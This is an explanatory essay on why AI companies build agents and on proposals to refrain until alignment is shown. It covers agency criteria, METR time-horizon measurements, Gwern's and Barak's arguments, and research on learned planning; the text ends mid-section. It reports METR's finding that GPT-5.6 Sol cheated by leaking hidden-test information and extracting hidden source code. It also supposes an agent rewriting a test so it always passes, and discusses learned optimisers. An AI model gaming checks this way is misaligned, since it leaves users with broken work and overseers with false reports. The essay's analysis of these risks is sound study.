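# Why AI Companies Build Agents, and Proposals to Refrain Until Alignment Is Shown

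## What an agentic system is, and what the proposal to refrain asks

An agentic AI system, or agent, pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with little human direction at each step. A tool AI returns information or a plan and leaves every action to a person. AI companies that offered chatbots in 2023 now sell agents, and nobody can yet show that their aims are safe. One proposal is that companies should not build the more capable agents until somebody can show that those agents' aims are safe, and that governments should enforce this.

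Suppose customers cannot log in to a piece of software, and an automatic test of the login page fails. A programmer using a tool AI copies the error message into a chat window, and the system returns a likely cause and a few lines of replacement code. She decides whether the explanation is plausible, pastes the lines into the file herself and runs the test. If it fails again, she returns to the chat with the new error, and again makes any change to the program herself.

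With an agent, the same programmer types "fix the login test" and goes to lunch. The system searches the files, edits some code, runs the test, reads the new error and edits again. Along the way it may install a missing package or change a setting that other parts of the program rely on. When she comes back, the login page may work, or the code may be a mess. Both systems could have the same knowledge of programming, but the agent chooses the steps and carries them out, and an hour may pass before a person looks at what it did.

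### Agency by degrees

Plenty of systems sit between those two. A chat assistant that runs a web search before it answers has already taken a step that nobody told it to take. This is why Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to sort systems into agents and non-agents. They list four characteristics that raise a system's agency, particularly in combination:

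- *Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it. "Fix the login test" does not tell the system which file to open.
- *Directness of impact* is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. The agent edits the program, while the chat window only displays text.
- *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it acts as if somebody had designed or trained it to achieve one particular, quantifiable objective. Here that would be a passing test, which is not quite the same thing as customers who can log in.
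- *Long-term planning* is the degree to which its designers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest, and the user may lose the ability to say which papers matter.

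Agency in this sense differs from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues do not consider them agentic because they work only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. The definition also does not imply that a system is conscious, or shift moral responsibility away from the people who build and run it. Chan and colleagues chose the word to counter a common view that developers fully control what their systems do. A sliding scale suits that purpose, but it is less suitable for legislation because a prohibition needs a cutoff.

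### What turns a model into an agent

A modern AI system is built around a trained model, a mathematical function that takes in text or images and puts out text or a prediction. Billions of adjustable numbers determine the output, and training changes them a little at a time until the outputs improve. No programmer writes the resulting rules, and nobody can read them from the numbers as they would read ordinary code.

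Reinforcement learning is the training method most closely tied to agents. In Sutton and Barto's textbook account, which Chan and colleagues quote, a learner selects actions, and its environment responds with new situations and rewards, which are numerical values the learner tries to maximise over time. For a coding model, the environment might be thousands of broken programs. The model attempts a repair, a computer runs the tests, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the moves from successful attempts. The method works best where a machine can check the result. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Reinforcement learning is also not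 the only route to an agent, since Chan and colleagues point out that models trained on broad data could already do some planning.

A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. The scaffold, which developers also call a harness, is the ordinary software around the model that supplies tools, memory and a loop. The scaffold sends the model the goal and a record of events so far. The model returns text that names an action, such as running a test. The scaffold executes the action, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model, repeating the loop until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

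The results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, show how much this layer matters. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored 99.9% with a specialised "Provider Adapter" harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one. A test of a model is therefore always partly a test of the software around it, and anyone with access to a capable model can try to build a better loop.

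Alignment is the property of a system whose aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. An agent told to fix the login test could rewrite the test so that it always passes. The objective would be met and the customers would still be locked out. Something close to this happens in practice. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task the model packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. It added that the wording of the prompts can also affect the rate, so the figure does not measure the model's own tendencies alone. (OpenAI's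 legal and communications staff had to approve the post, which gives no obvious reason to think it too harsh on the company.)

### The tool proposal of 2012

The idea of building tools instead of agents is older than any of these products. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised it in a 2011 discussion with Jaan Tallinn. He set it out in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with making very advanced AI "friendly". *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage in which he uses Google Maps as his model of a tool. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anybody, because it only displays results.

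Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions, which an early reply, *Tools versus agents*, presents side by side. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well, while an agent executes A. Karnofsky argued that the calculation is a separate step in nearly all existing software, so programmers can choose which of the two follows it. He expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, and thought it would be extremely useful and much safer in that form.

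The replies criticized the reliance on a summary. *Tools versus agents* imagines a system that looks for ways to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A person would reject the first plan if it were described that way. But Stuart Armstrong, another early critic, observed that a summary may leave out the drawback people would care about, or present the plan as attractively as possible. Karnofsky's safety argument depends on the person being able to judge the plan, as a driver can judge a route on a map, but nobody can judge a plan of ten thousand steps in a field they do not understand. Gwern Branwen later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would also be more intelligent and more economically valuable than tools.

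For about a decade this argument was about hypothetical machines. As late as 2023, Chan and colleagues wrote that systems able to make decisions in an open-ended environment over long periods had not been widely deployed to the public. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in late 2023 Anthropic's Claude was a chatbot that could not look anything up on the internet. Two years later Anthropic said that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat application. By 2026 supervising software agents was routine enough to have its own research literature, such as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). *Research acceleration* (2026), an OpenAI report that centres on coding agents, states that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use reached $2,400 at list prices in October 2026.

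### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of this change is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success p for a task that takes a human time t:

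p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t))

The numbers a and b come from the fit. The 50% horizon is the point where the curve crosses one half, which is t = e^(a/b).

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and the human times for those are more often guesses. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

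The twelve hours refers to how long the work would take a person, and agents typically finish several times faster. That person is something like a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic. Even within the test suite, a horizon doesn't guarantee success. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

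Outside analysts have found the trend more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in the human times at every step of the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

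The bigger doubt is whether the benchmark results carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares METR's chart, where Claude Mythos Preview reaches 4 hours at 80% success, with figures from inside the companies. At the same success rate, he gets around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The results are less bleak at a lower success rate. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That self-reported figure is still well short of the benchmark, but it doubled in seven months on work the company wanted done.

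METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. Newsroom America reports that it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models' judgement lags behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Current agents, then, can often do hours of checkable work unsupervised, but they fail often enough that someone should supervise them.

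### The proposal in three parts

The proposal to refrain starts with a pledge by companies not to build certain kinds of agents, usually those that plan and pursue a goal over long periods. The pledge would rule out a system that could run a business for a year, but might well allow a coding agent that repairs one login page. Deciding exactly where to draw the line is hard.

The pledge lasts until alignment has been shown to a stated standard, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build. A company would need positive evidence that the system's aims and conduct match what people intend; the absence of a demonstrated danger would not be enough. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano recently called for a pause that would similarly last until alignment and security are in a much better place, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

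Finally, governments turn the pledge into law. A pledge binds only the companies that make it, and a company that keeps it may lose the market to a rival that builds the forbidden system. A law would bind the rival too, at least within the country's jurisdiction.

The proposal is narrower than a ban on all AI. Chat windows that explain error messages would remain legal, as would route planners and programs that classify medical images. The proposal also sets no end date, unlike a six-month moratorium, which expires regardless of what researchers have learned. The restriction could end next year or never, depending on what the test requires and whether any system can pass it.

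The proposal also differs from a rule about product release, and this difference is less obvious but probably matters more. A release rule would let a company build whatever it liked as long as it did not sell it. But agents do much of their most consequential work before any customer sees them. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026, and Rodriguez reports that the evidence included three internal models better than any the public had seen. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from the company's use of its own AI in research. A release rule would not restrict any of this internal work, which is why the proposal applies to building and running the system.

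## Why systems that choose actions outperform systems that only answer

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents get more done than tools because no person slows them down, and that they also think better because good thinking involves choosing what to work out, what to look up and what to try next. The claim about thinking is more surprising than the one about speed, which is close to common sense. If agents do think better, a company that builds only tools ends up with worse answers as well as slower ones.

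### A person in the loop sets the speed

The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person takes up a share h of the time in a process, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of each decision.

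The penalty grows as models improve. Suppose the programmer with the broken login page spends five minutes on each suggestion, and the model takes five minutes to answer. An instant model would only halve the time per round, and her work would then account for all of the delay.

People also add mistakes. In advanced chess, where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly chose from moves the program suggested. According to Gwern, from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as a misclick. Most paid work hasn't reached that point. OpenAI's agents still fail at many of the company's research tasks, so a person who checks the results catches many mistakes.

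### Thinking as a series of choices

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose only to answer, as a tool does, so it matches the tool when other actions don't help and outperforms it when they do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and plans far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. It also compares only the best possible version of each and doesn't show how large the gap is. A real agent can easily do worse than a system that only answers, for example by installing the wrong software package.

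So the argument depends mainly on Gwern's long list of places where choosing improves results. Within a single computation, a network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing and whether to consult a memory or a database. During training, a system can choose which examples to learn from next and how large an adjustment to make after each one. It can also request the kind of new data that would improve it most. It can help design its successor by searching over the size, layout and settings of the next network. And it can act in the outside world and learn from the results.

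He illustrates the last kind of choice with a robot arm. Someone trains a system on recordings of thousands of random arm movements. Gripping an object takes a long sequence of precise movements, so the recordings probably contain no successful grip for the system to learn from. A system that tries its best guess, sees how close it came and tries again can learn to grip the object. Human experts avoid the stupidest mistakes, so a system trained on recordings of them never sees how to recover from those mistakes.

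Gwern concedes that all this is harder to build and can take much more computing power to train. A bigger problem with using the list against the tool proposal is that most of what it describes happens inside the developer's own computers. A system can pick its own training examples without being able to send an email. Gwern counts every such choice as agency, but the people who want to restrict agents mostly worry about systems that pursue goals in the world over long periods. A rule against those systems would still allow many of these gains. The largest losses would come where the useful information appears only after somebody acts.

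### Three small calculations

Repeated attempts are the simplest way to see why acting helps. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has probability p = 0.1 of being right, the chance that at least one of k = 20 independent attempts is right is about 88%. A mediocre model can therefore perform like a good one, provided something can recognise the right answer. A tool would give the programmer 20 candidate repairs, about 18 of them wrong, whereas an agent can run the test on each and return one that passes.

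Noticing errors is valuable in long jobs. If a job has 100 steps, each step works 99% of the time, and any unrepaired error ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the system catches and repairs half its errors, each step is effectively 99.5% reliable and the chance rises to about 61%. A tool that writes out all 100 steps in advance gets much less of this benefit, because it can't check the result of one step before writing the next.

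The third calculation shows that choosing which tests to run can greatly reduce the number needed. An engineer wants to find the temperature at which a component fails, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. If she can only use randomly chosen past tests, she needs on the order of 1,000 before there is likely to be one that close to the cut-off on each side. If she can choose each test, she starts in the middle and halves the remaining range every time, so ten tests are enough (2^10 = 1,024). In general, the number of examples falls from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε), where ε is the error she will accept. This is a toy problem with one cut-off and no noise, and real data is rarely so simple. A tool that only recommended each test would save as many tests, but it would have to wait for her to run each of the ten.

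### Search in Go and in arithmetic puzzles

DeepMind measured the value of search in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, plus an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses the network to look ahead through possible continuations, choosing the move with the highest Q + U at each point. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's initial probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus makes the search try promising moves early, then shrinks as it explores them further. The program then favours the moves that the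 search visited most.

To separate the network's contribution from that of the search, Silver and colleagues entered the network alone in a tournament, where it played its most probable move. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055. With search and five seconds of thinking time per move, the rating was 5,185. A gap of 200 points corresponds to winning 75% of games, so at a gap of 2,130 the network alone would almost never win. It was still nearly as strong as an earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion and was rated 3,144 using its own search.

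The network had also learned much of its skill from the search. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations before each move, and the developers adjusted the network to bring its initial predictions closer to the results of the search. The improved network then made the next round of search stronger. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained another network on expert human games. It predicted human experts' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

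AlphaGo Zero is excellent evidence that search improves performance, but weak evidence that acting without supervision does. Go is close to ideal for its method because the rules provide a perfect simulator and a clear winner. The program also did all its exploring in simulation, so it would have been just as strong if it had only displayed its chosen move for a person to play, which would have made it a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

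The same goes for the best-known early experiment with language models. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles from the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. A program prompted GPT-4 to propose possible next steps, then to judge, three times for each proposal, whether the remaining numbers could still make 24 ("sure", "maybe" or "impossible"). The program kept the five best partial solutions and repeated the process until it had a full equation.

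| Method, all with GPT-4 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One answer with written steps | 4.0% |
| One direct answer | 7.3% |
| Most common answer among 100 with written steps | 9.0% |
| Up to ten corrections, with feedback on whether the equation is right | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers, with a perfect checker | 33% |
| Best of 100 answers with written steps, with a perfect checker | 49% |
| Tree search that keeps one partial solution | 45% |
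| Tree search that keeps five | 74% |

With p = 0.04 and k = 100, the formula for repeated attempts predicts a success rate of 98%, but the measured rate was 49%. This is probably because 4% is an average over some puzzles where GPT-4 had a decent chance on each attempt and others where it had almost none, so another hundred attempts wouldn't have helped. Tree search did better because it could abandon a bad start. About 60% of the answers with written steps had already failed after the first step, but GPT-4 continued them anyway.

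*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the improvement took roughly 280 model calls per puzzle instead of one, with four calls for each of around 70 partial solutions. GPT-4 is long out of date, and developers now train models to explore some partial solutions in their own reasoning.

### The same model in different software

ARC-AGI-3 provides a current comparison in which the model has to act. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by making moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the full results behind Astra's two headline scores.

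In the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long histories so that the model can still use earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

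| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at full effort. On the games that both setups solved, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and ran about 3.66 times faster. Longer reasoning made hardly any difference in the adapter but a large one in the Standard harness, although a little reasoning there was worse than none.

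OpenAI had already found a plausible cause with an earlier model. Its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, and the post ends by recommending the company's programming interface. But ARC Prize's results with Astra suggest the same thing.

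The comparison shows how much performance can go unused in a finished model, because the adapter gave the trained network a better memory without changing the network itself. Both harnesses run an agent, so none of this compares an agent with a tool. A system that only answered questions couldn't take the test, because nobody can tell it the rules in advance.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third setup, in which the model could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against what it observed, all without being told which programs to write. Gwern's list of choices that make a system more intelligent includes this kind of use of outside software.

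More scaffolding doesn't always help. In a 2026 competition on the same benchmark, ARC Prize found that one of the three prize-winning entries got its best score with all its extra components turned off. Gains from longer reasoning also typically level off, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. A good harness removes a specific obstacle, which in Astra's case was forgetting, and extra parts that don't remove one may hurt performance.

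### The forklift objection

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks Gwern gives agency too much credit. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he suggests that a large language model is like a forklift for intelligence, which a person or an AI agent can drive. Barak is much weaker than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, but he and a forklift together are stronger than she is. That strength belongs to the whole system, and the forklift has no plans of its own.

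Barak argues that if more computation means more intelligence, most of an agent's intelligence comes from its text predictor, which isn't itself an agent. Developers build a language model mainly by training it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous fixed collection. Barak estimates that this stage used 99.9% of the computation behind a system such as GPT-3.5, and that a light "adapter" then turned the predictor into a useful chatbot. Learning from actions can't easily replace the prediction stage, because a system that must act and wait for a reward can't make trillions of training adjustments.

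Barak accepts that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that tools alone won't bring the same economic benefits. He also concludes that a future with many competing agents is more likely than one with a single dominant agent, since all of them can use the same AI tools.

I think he is largely right about where the intelligence of those models came from, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores still give him some support. In the Standard harness, going from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a bigger gain than changing the harness produced. But the 99.9% figure is from 2023, and reinforcement learning has since driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, so the adapter is probably thicker now. AlphaGo Zero is also a partial counterexample, since it learned everything from its own games, although it had a perfect simulator.

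The split between predictors and agents matters less than it seems to whether companies will build agents. A commenter on Barak's post replied that anyone can very easily turn a good predictor into an agent, and that competition pushes people to do so. If the predictor accounts for 99.9% of the computation, the figure Barak gives, then a company that has paid for a predictor can build an agent at little extra expense, even if it promised to build only predictors.

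*LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that every improvement in non-agentic models will make the first serious agents more capable when they arrive. If agents are coming anyway, it might be safer to build them early, while the predictors they draw on are still weak. But the proposal to refrain aims to keep agents from being built until alignment is shown. If it has a decent chance of succeeding, building them early would make little sense as a safety measure.

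A tool's own advice can also lead its user to make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a person who asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources she controls. Those resources include the AI, which may be better at the job than anything else she has, so an honest answer might well be to let it run the project. This requires only that the question be broad enough to allow that answer and that the person be willing to follow it, even if the AI has no hidden motive.

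### Where search stops helping

Every one of these gains depends on a checker that can tell good results from bad ones, and a checker that is fine for easy problems can be nearly useless for hard ones. Suppose a model is right on 10% of attempts, and its checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 69% of the time. On a harder problem, where the model is right on 1% of attempts, the checker accepts 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 17% of the time, however many attempts the model makes.

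Software tests and mathematical proofs are good ways to check a system's work, and human judgment is often less reliable. Gwern notes that OpenAI had serious trouble getting reliable human ratings for its models, because raters were fooled by text that was fluent but wrong, or that was outside their knowledge. It may take years before anyone can check whether a research direction or company strategy was a good choice. This limits how far the gains in coding should carry over to other work, and it is consistent with METR's disappointment with the evaluations that models designed.

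Search also requires attempts that use few resources and can be undone. AlphaGo Zero could run 1,600 simulations before each move without affecting the real game. Nobody can run a drug trial that way, or send a customer 20 different emails and keep only the best. The formula for repeated attempts also applies to accidents. If each attempt has a 1% chance of wiping a database with no backup, 20 attempts have an 18% chance of wiping it. An agent can practice in a simulation first, but it will also learn the simulation's mistakes. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and clear goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

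When a system generates many plans and keeps the one that scores highest, it favors both good plans and plans whose scores are too high. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Then, on average, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. A wider search still finds better plans, but they are not as good as they look. If the errors are occasionally enormous, a wide enough search will mostly find those errors, and the winning plan may be no better than one picked at random. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks exploited an error of this kind.

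A successful product can use a flawed score for a long time. Gwern describes how YouTube moved from predicting the next video to using a reinforcement learner that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that the system could "lead the users toward a different state". A score built from users' viewing may not capture whether they would have chosen that state for themselves.

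Gwern suspects something similar of Google Maps, which was Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool. Google presumably runs constant experiments on millions of drivers and keeps the changes that increase user traffic and advertising revenue. The app itself only displays routes, but the app and the experiments together look much more like an agent.

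## Whether agents can arise when nobody sets out to build one

If Gwern's suspicion about Google Maps is right, a company can end up running something like an agent without deciding to build one. People often confuse this worry with another, that an agent built on purpose will acquire aims nobody chose. A pledge not to build agents would address that second worry, but it wouldn't stop an agent from arising by accident.

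A tool could become an agent in at least four ways. Training could produce a network that plans internally, or a model could learn to imitate the people whose text it predicts. A planner could recommend plans that put the planner in charge. The simplest way is for a user to run the model in a loop.

### Search that training finds by itself

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches through possible values for a network's parameters. It often produces a network that only applies rules of thumb, but it might find one that runs its own search. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser; a plainer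 name is a learned optimiser.

Whether a network counts as a learned optimiser depends on what happens inside it, so nobody can tell just by watching it perform well. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. An image classifier can likewise make few mistakes without searching for anything.

Whether training favours internal search depends largely on the task. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search would add nothing. Hubinger and colleagues expect the balance to shift as situations become more varied, and they give a toy model of why. Suppose a task comes in N versions, each needing a completely different approach. Training has a budget P of optimisation, measured roughly by how many times it can halve the set of possible solutions. It can spend f(x) of the budget on a network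 that does an amount x of searching for itself, and the rest on rules of thumb. The rules of thumb have to cover all N versions, while the network can aim its whole search at whichever version turns up. The total optimisation for each version is therefore

(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this largest.

As an invented example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 versions, the best choice is x = 5, which gives a total of 1,002.5, compared with 1,000 for a network that does no searching. With 100 versions, the best choice is x = 50, which raises the total from 100 to 125. With 200 versions, the best choice is x = 100, which doubles the total from 50 to 100 and uses the whole training budget. Hubinger and colleagues warn that many of their assumptions are questionable, including the assumption that a searching network is about equally hard to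 find however many versions there are.

They list several other conditions that could matter:

- Pressure towards simple solutions favours search. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a short program that can solve any maze, so training might find the program even if it only ever uses one maze.
- Large networks can represent more algorithms, and memory lets a network save intermediate results and continue a long calculation.
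- Predicting people may require a network to model how people pursue goals, and it could reuse the same machinery to pursue goals itself.
- A penalty on running time works against search, because it rewards a network for having the answer ready.
- Training usually improves a network in small steps. If half a search algorithm is no better than none, training may never reach the whole one.

AI companies have since moved towards most of the conditions that favour search. They train single large models on very varied tasks and let them write long stretches of reasoning before answering, which provides memory and time. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues were certain that existing systems did not produce dangerous learned optimisers, and they said the conditions for producing one were very poorly understood. They didn't offer an experiment, partly because nobody had a good way to check inside a network.

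### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Hubinger and colleagues also guessed that a network that played chess well without a separate search program would have to learn something like a search internally. Five years later, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this guess on Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that, like AlphaGo Zero, combines a network with a tree search. The paper studied only the network, which processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move. Without the tree search, the network is still rated above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

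The obvious difficulty is that a network could find good moves by recognising familiar patterns, without considering what happens next. Jenner and colleagues therefore started with 900,000 chess puzzles, discarded those that a weaker network could solve, and kept only those that Leela solved. This left 22,500 hard puzzles. They then ran three tests for whether the network represents its own next move but one, the move it will make after the opponent replies:

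1. They changed a detail of the board, such as adding a piece, and copied the network's internal values for a single square from the altered position into the original one. When they did this in a middle layer for the square where the later move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average. That is enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged only 0.55.
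2. They found a component that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.
3. They trained a simple program to read the later move from the network's internal values, and it was right 92% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in these positions. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it always does so, and their filtering favoured puzzles with sacrifices, where the results were also stronger. Leela's developers train the network to predict the moves that a tree search selects, so they were more or less training it to look ahead, even though nobody programmed it to do so.

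Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, though this varies a lot with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the look-ahead tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to see whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden, and concluded that the network's learned priors, its general tendencies to favor certain moves, can override look-ahead. So finding a search inside a network doesn't show that the search determines what the network does.

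A network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, gives a cleaner test because it had no search program to copy. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied such a network, trained by reinforcement learning. "Model-free" means that its designers gave it no simulator for testing moves before making them. The researchers found internal signs of concepts useful for planning, watched plans form from them, and showed that altering the plans changed the network's moves. The learned method resembled a search running forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at the same time. The plans appeared at about the same stage of training as the network's ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

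Bush and colleagues call this the first mechanistic evidence that such agents can learn to plan. It shows that reinforcement learning can produce search without anyone writing a search algorithm, which is the part of the 2019 argument that most needed evidence. But the Sokoban network was already an agent that its designers had trained to win a game. Neither it nor Leela shows any sign of a goal outside its game, and Leela's network does nothing until somebody gives it a position.

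Hubinger and colleagues were more careful about this gap than many people who cite them. They worry about a system that pushes the world towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system that uses search has enough structure to do this, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

### Models that imitate people

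Most of the text that a language model learns to predict came from people who were trying to achieve something. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that predicting text well therefore requires guessing about its author. If a document begins by claiming that a vegetable is sentient, the model will predict the next sentence better if it infers what else such an author would believe.

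Andreas illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. One group of authors believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and a third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them, without telling it which group had written each article. Halfway through an article, a simple readout of the network's internal state could identify the author's group with 98% accuracy. When he set that state to the average for the first group, 89% of the articles the network generated fitted that group's beliefs.

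Andreas describes a similar result from real text. Radford and colleagues had earlier trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a reviewer liked the product, and it predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews were favourable. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

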